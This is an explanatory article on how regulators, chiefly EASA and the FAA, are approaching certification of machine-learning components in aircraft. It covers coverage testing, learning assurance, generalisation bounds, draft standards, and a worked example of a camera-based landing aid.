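For example, the software might have a rule that the aircraft should climb if it is at its minimum height and the runway is not in view. Level C requires only one test in which the aircraft climbs, because that test runs the statement. Level B also requires a test in which it doesn't climb. Level A requires three tests: one at minimum height without the runway in view, one that changes only the height, and one that changes only the view of the runway. If a programmer had added a line that nobody asked for, such as one that idles the engine below 60 knots, the tests would probably never run it, and the measurement would show that it had not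 been run.

The code that runs a neural network can meet all of this, since it is short, repeats the same arithmetic and traces easily to a requirement to do that arithmetic. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight traces to a requirement such as "follow the centreline". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 percent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. One picture of a runway could therefore meet a coverage target that takes thousands of tests for ordinary software. When TaxiNet followed a stripe at the side of the runway, it ran the same lines of code as when it followed the centreline, so there was no untested line to find.

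The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In working out what should replace it, EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA began with individual projects.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to a person. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, numbered 0 to 3. The finer divisions in the table come from Bezzecchi and colleagues and from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest guidance. The landing examples are illustrative.

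| Level | Role of the AI | Example in a landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts camera recordings for later study |
| 1A, 1B | Helps a person perceive (1A) or decide (1B) | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2A, 2B | Acts by itself while a person oversees it and can override it | Flies the approach while the pilot watches |
| 3A | Has full authority, and a person steps in when alerted | Lands the aircraft while a remote supervisor handles alerts |
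| 3B | Has full authority, with nobody involved | Lands the aircraft unwatched |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system only advises the crew, but an error may still be catastrophic if its advice could lead them to fly into the ground.

For subtle failures, the difference between 3A and 3B may be smaller than it looks. A supervisor at 3A acts on alerts, and a subtle failure doesn't trigger one. Unless a separate monitor detects the error, having a supervisor doesn't help.

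### Learning assurance and the second V

EASA replaces tracing with learning assurance, which is evidence that the maker has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and also works on inputs it has not seen. EASA set out the objectives for learning assurance in Issue 02 of a concept paper in March 2024. They are not binding, but according to its AI roadmap, EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for one product.

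Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements and design run down one side, and testing runs up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes W. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* shows the W running alongside the ordinary V for the non-AI parts and the safety assessment. In outline:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from the aircraft's requirements, including its operational design domain.
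2. They collect and label data, check its quality and split it into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They train the model and verify it on the test data.
4. They freeze it and convert it to run on the flight computer.
5. They verify the converted model, then the whole system, against the original requirements.

In the fourth step, a maker has to show that the conversion did not degrade the model's behaviour. Any later change of hardware or development tools requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds. Lockheed Martin's policy for a simulated F-16 flew a different path on a different graphics processor, which is a good reason for this rule.

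The operational design domain partly replaces tracing outputs to requirements. An investigator cannot say which requirement produced a given output, but can say whether the conditions were among those the maker had declared and tested. This works less well when the domain omits a condition that mattered. TaxiNet's stripe appeared on an ordinary runway on a clear morning, so a list of weather and lighting conditions would have covered that morning without accounting for the stripe.

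EASA also asks for detailed explanations for engineers and investigators, brief ones for pilots, and recordings that let investigators examine the model's behaviour afterwards.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if they learned from labelled examples before installation. Putting the network inside a larger system also doesn't reduce the evidence a maker must provide, so if the function is level C, the network needs level C evidence.

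Luettig and colleagues tried this process on their device-recognition network and met its main objectives. Many of the other objectives did not apply because EASA wrote them for systems with a human user, and the network runs without one.

### How much a test set can promise

In one of its objectives, EASA asks makers to quantify generalisation, which is how much worse the model might do on new inputs than on those it has seen. EASA paid for research on this through a project called MLEAP, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money, according to EASA's slides. For the project, a French national laboratory, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis studied how to show that data are complete and representative, that a model generalises, and that it is robust to small changes in its inputs.

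A simple version of the calculation shows why generalisation needed a research project. Suppose a maker tests a finished network on n independent images it has never seen. With 95 percent confidence, the true error rate is at most

measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)

With 10,000 images, the second term is about 0.012, so a network that was wrong on 1 percent of them is probably wrong on at most 2.2 percent of all such images.

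It would be convenient to get a guarantee from the training images, since there are usually more of those. But training picked this network because it did well on them, so the formula has to allow for every network that training could have picked:

√((ln(number of possible networks) + 3) / 2n)

One of the small ACAS Xu networks has about 13,300 weights. At 32 bits each, there are 2 to the power of 425,600 possible networks, and the logarithm of that number is about 295,000. With 10,000 training examples, the formula gives

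√(295,003 / 20,000) ≈ 3.8

The error rate is then guaranteed to be at most 380 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Lowering that limit to one percentage point would take about 1.5 billion training examples. Researchers have sharper formulas, but these also tend to give loose limits for large networks, so makers depend heavily on separate test data.

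Like the margins from conformal prediction, both formulas hold only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. LARD 2.0's detectors did well on images from one simulator and poorly on images from other sources, so a good guarantee based on that simulator's images would not have applied to the others.

### From guidance to binding rules

Special conditions let EASA handle one project at a time. On November 10, 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a first proposal for turning the guidance into general rules.

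The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets the requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules have to take these requirements into account. A maker should therefore meet them through EASA's process instead of a separate one. On its page for the proposal, EASA describes the new text as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

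EASA's first proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, but does not by itself change the rules for specific kinds of aircraft, such as drones or large aeroplanes. A second proposal is supposed to do that. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. EASA had planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to its announcement, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the second proposal was still to come. Comments on the first had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

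On June 3, 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of facts and rules) and Level 3, which EASA notes opens the way to operations where the human user is remote or absent. European civil guidance therefore covers learned controllers like those on the X-62A for the first time, though only in draft form.

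The blog summary describes three ideas in the draft that matter for subtle failures.

Delegated oversight would let an independent system replace the human monitor at Level 3. This resembles run-time assurance and has the same weakness when the independent system relies on the same faulty data as the aircraft.

In shadow operations, a system would run on real flights without controlling anything, so engineers could compare its outputs with what the aircraft did. This seems a good way to find a constant error, because another source may reveal the true position. It is less good at finding errors that grow, because the loop is open and a wrong estimate doesn't steer the aircraft to a place where the next estimate is worse.

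The third idea, net safety benefit, is more contentious. Regulators have traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. The draft would let a system that makes flying safer overall drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Auto GCAS illustrates the case for this, since the Air Force can count the pilots the system has saved. The harm is harder to count because a subtle error may leave no evidence.

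### A joint standard that is still a draft

Regulators prefer pointing to an industry standard over writing every detail themselves, as they do with DO-178C. SAE International, an American body, calls the machine learning standard ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee has worked on such guidance since 2019.

The planned standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target date of December 31, 2026. A study of what it would take to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

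The first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled data, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on what evidence to require for levels A and B. It has also left out human factors and information security for now.

The standard treats a learned model, together with the software that prepares its inputs and outputs, as a "machine learning constituent", a unit with its own requirements and tests. The presentation says that a deployed model is software, and so is either correct or incorrect, but also that safety in machine learning comes down to performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. Both statements can be true if the requirement includes an error rate. A network that misplaces the runway once in 1,000 images is "correct" if its requirement allows that rate. But then some misleading outputs are part of the approved behaviour, and the rest of the aircraft has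 to tolerate them.

EASA has worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rules. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how a maker develops the model and too little on the finished model.

The TaxiNet case suggests that neither approach is enough by itself. A careful check of the training data would probably have revealed the missing times of day, but both that check and a measurement of the finished network's average error could have missed the stripe.

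### The FAA and a cruise altitude

The FAA started later, and *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) dates its effort to an advisory committee's recommendation in 2022. The agency began writing its roadmap in May 2023 and published it in 2024.

The FAA's AI roadmap sets out principles and leaves the detailed rules for later. The FAA wants to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, start with low-risk functions, and get early experience from drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It will begin with "learned" AI, which is frozen before installation, and move on later to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it.

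The FAA handles new questions through an issue paper, a document in which it and one applicant agree on how the applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace used this route for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. A wrong recommendation would usually just waste fuel, so the function is level D.

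Collins chose it for that reason. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the aim was to test the certification path and that this took over a year of direct work with the FAA (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The company described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved the method of showing compliance.

That is progress, but it is an agreement about evidence and does not show that the product is in service. It also provides little information about functions where a wrong answer would do more than waste fuel.

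*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a government-archived research report, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Its research ended in 2024, but the recommendation still does not fit well with the FAA's preference for existing processes. The FAA will most likely keep its general framework and document the new methods in issue papers until a standard can incorporate them.

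### The product that was supposed to be first

The Swiss company Daedalean seemed likely to get the first safety-critical approval. Its PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft and warn the pilot of a small plane. The two regulators have been reviewing it together, at level C.

In *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, Warwick gave early 2025 as the expected certification date. By June 2025, that date had moved to the end of the year, according to sponsored content in AIN (2025), which also reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

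There is no sign of an approval since then. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from July 2026, still treats the move from decision support to safety-critical roles as a future challenge. In September, EASA's conference paper said that industry was exploring AI that assists aircrews. An approval in the autumn could have gone unreported, but that seems unlikely for a world first.

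Some news about AI in certification concerns the regulator's own tools, not the approval of AI on board aircraft. For example, Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA is looking into AI to help it certify novel aircraft.

### A camera-based landing aid, step by step

EASA's concept paper includes a visual landing system among its worked examples. The example here is a simpler, invented system. A forward camera feeds images to a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a display shows the pilot where to fly.

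The severity of a failure depends on whether the pilot can check the system's output. In clear daylight, losing the display is a minor failure condition because the pilot can look out of the window. A misleading position might be major, because it could draw the aircraft off the approach before the pilot noticed. In cloud, with no other guidance, the same error could be catastrophic. The same network therefore needs level C for use in clear daylight and level A for use in cloud. EASA's initial policy and the draft standard both stop at level C, so only the daylight use has a route to approval.

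The "major" classification assumes that the pilot will notice when the system is wrong. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the complacency experiments support the warning. If pilots come to follow the display without looking outside, "major" understates the severity of a failure.

Next comes the data. Suppose the maker declares six kinds of light, five of weather, four runway surfaces and ten ranges of distance:

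6 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 1,200 combinations

The maker needs 120,000 images to have 100 for each of the 1,200 combinations of features, which is slightly more than LARD 2.0 contains. Adding five yes-or-no features, such as whether the runway is wet or another one crosses it, multiplies this by 32, to 3.84 million. Nobody collects data for a feature that is not on the list, so an odd stripe would appear in the images only by chance.

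The maker then has to describe the trained network's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA has discussed with industry, which for this display could mean the following:

| Characteristic | Evidence for the landing aid |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its positions match the labels in the data used to build it |
| Behaviour | What it outputs inside the declared conditions, and outside them, for example at night |
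| Expected error | How large its errors are on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | How sure the maker can be, statistically, that its outputs are good |
| Sensitivity | How far the position moves when glare or a slight blur changes the image |
| Data completeness | Whether the images cover the whole range of declared conditions |

The usual target for a major failure condition is at most one occurrence per 100,000 flight hours. If each flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, a misleading position may occur on one approach in 50,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 150,000 approaches without such an error. A hundred aircraft making ten approaches a day could fly them in 150 days, which is expensive but conceivable. For an error classed as catastrophic, the same calculation gives 1.5 billion approaches, which would take the same fleet more than 4,000 years. The line after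 level C is partly a matter of caution, but this calculation also supports it.

A monitor reduces how much testing the network needs. If an independent check catches 99 out of 100 bad positions, the network can be allowed to be wrong on one approach in 500, and 1,500 approaches without an error would show that it meets that limit. The maker also has to test the monitor on at least 300 faults, and the monitor has to catch them all. Those faults have to resemble the ones that will happen in service, including any that the monitor is known to handle badly, such as a slipped camera.

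Finally, the maker freezes the network, shows that it gives the same answers on the flight computer, and verifies the surrounding code under DO-178C as usual. After approval, the airline or the maker has to keep watching for changes in the world, such as a repainted runway, that can make a correct network wrong even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

### Taking the risk in testing

Military aircraft don't need a civil certificate. The US Air Force decides whether its own aircraft may fly. Under Defense Department practice, a named official accepts any remaining risk, and more senior officials accept greater risks.

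After the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response to the crash validated the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). This means flying early, accepting that an aircraft may be lost, and fixing faults before a squadron depends on the aircraft.

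This is a reasonable trade with nobody on board and an empty desert below, and it produces evidence that simulation cannot, as the crash showed. A civil regulator could hardly make the same trade with a passenger aircraft.

The trade-off works only for faults that appear during testing. A rare fault will probably stay hidden through 100 test flights, and the Air Force will still carry it into operations. A subtle fault can occur on a test flight and go unnoticed. General Atomics found the wrong weight and balance within weeks because the error destroyed an aircraft. An autopilot that flew slightly off its path might not have prompted a review. Helfrich was also judging his own programme, and one crash followed by one repair is weak evidence for the word "validates".

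### Keep it out, contain it, or certify it

The level C limit in effect keeps machine learning out of functions where an error could kill people. This has little drawback where conventional software already works, but a larger one for tasks like seeing an obstacle on a runway, where hand-written rules do badly and the alternative may be a tired pilot.

Joby Aviation favours containing faults in the machine-learned parts of its software. At the panel Evans reported on, Joby's Jean-Guillaume Durand said that, as of 2025, only three functions in the company's autonomy software used machine learning, which are navigation without satellites, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. He wants each learned part surrounded by hardware and software that detect faults, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. This is essentially run-time assurance, which handles large errors much better than small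 ones.

Ford argued that a regulator should verify the network directly, by its behaviour and its effect on safety, just as it should verify ordinary code. He also stressed that a frozen network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. This helps with testing because engineers can reproduce a failure, but it is less reassuring about safety, because TaxiNet would misread the same shadow in the same way every afternoon.

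Another advantage of judging by behaviour is that nobody has to interpret 13,000 weights, but regulators need a way to examine enough behaviour. Jon Damush of uAvionix told the same panel that certification should accept more simulation because physical testing cannot keep up. Simulation may well be enough for functions at level C or D, provided that somebody compares the simulator with real flights. For level A, neither simulation nor proof can yet cover all the images a camera might take, and the people who want to certify networks for such jobs have not explained how they would deal with the rest.

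The three positions differ less in practice than in argument. Collins began with a function where errors have minor consequences, Joby limits learning to a few tasks, and EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 includes an overseer that closely resembles a monitor.

Updates to trained models may cause more disagreement. Durand suggested that makers could periodically replace a model with a better one without recertifying the aircraft from scratch. Airlines would welcome that, and makers could correct newly discovered faults quickly. But retraining can make a network worse in some situations even as its average error falls, as happened with TaxiNet. A regulator that sees only the new average would approve the update.
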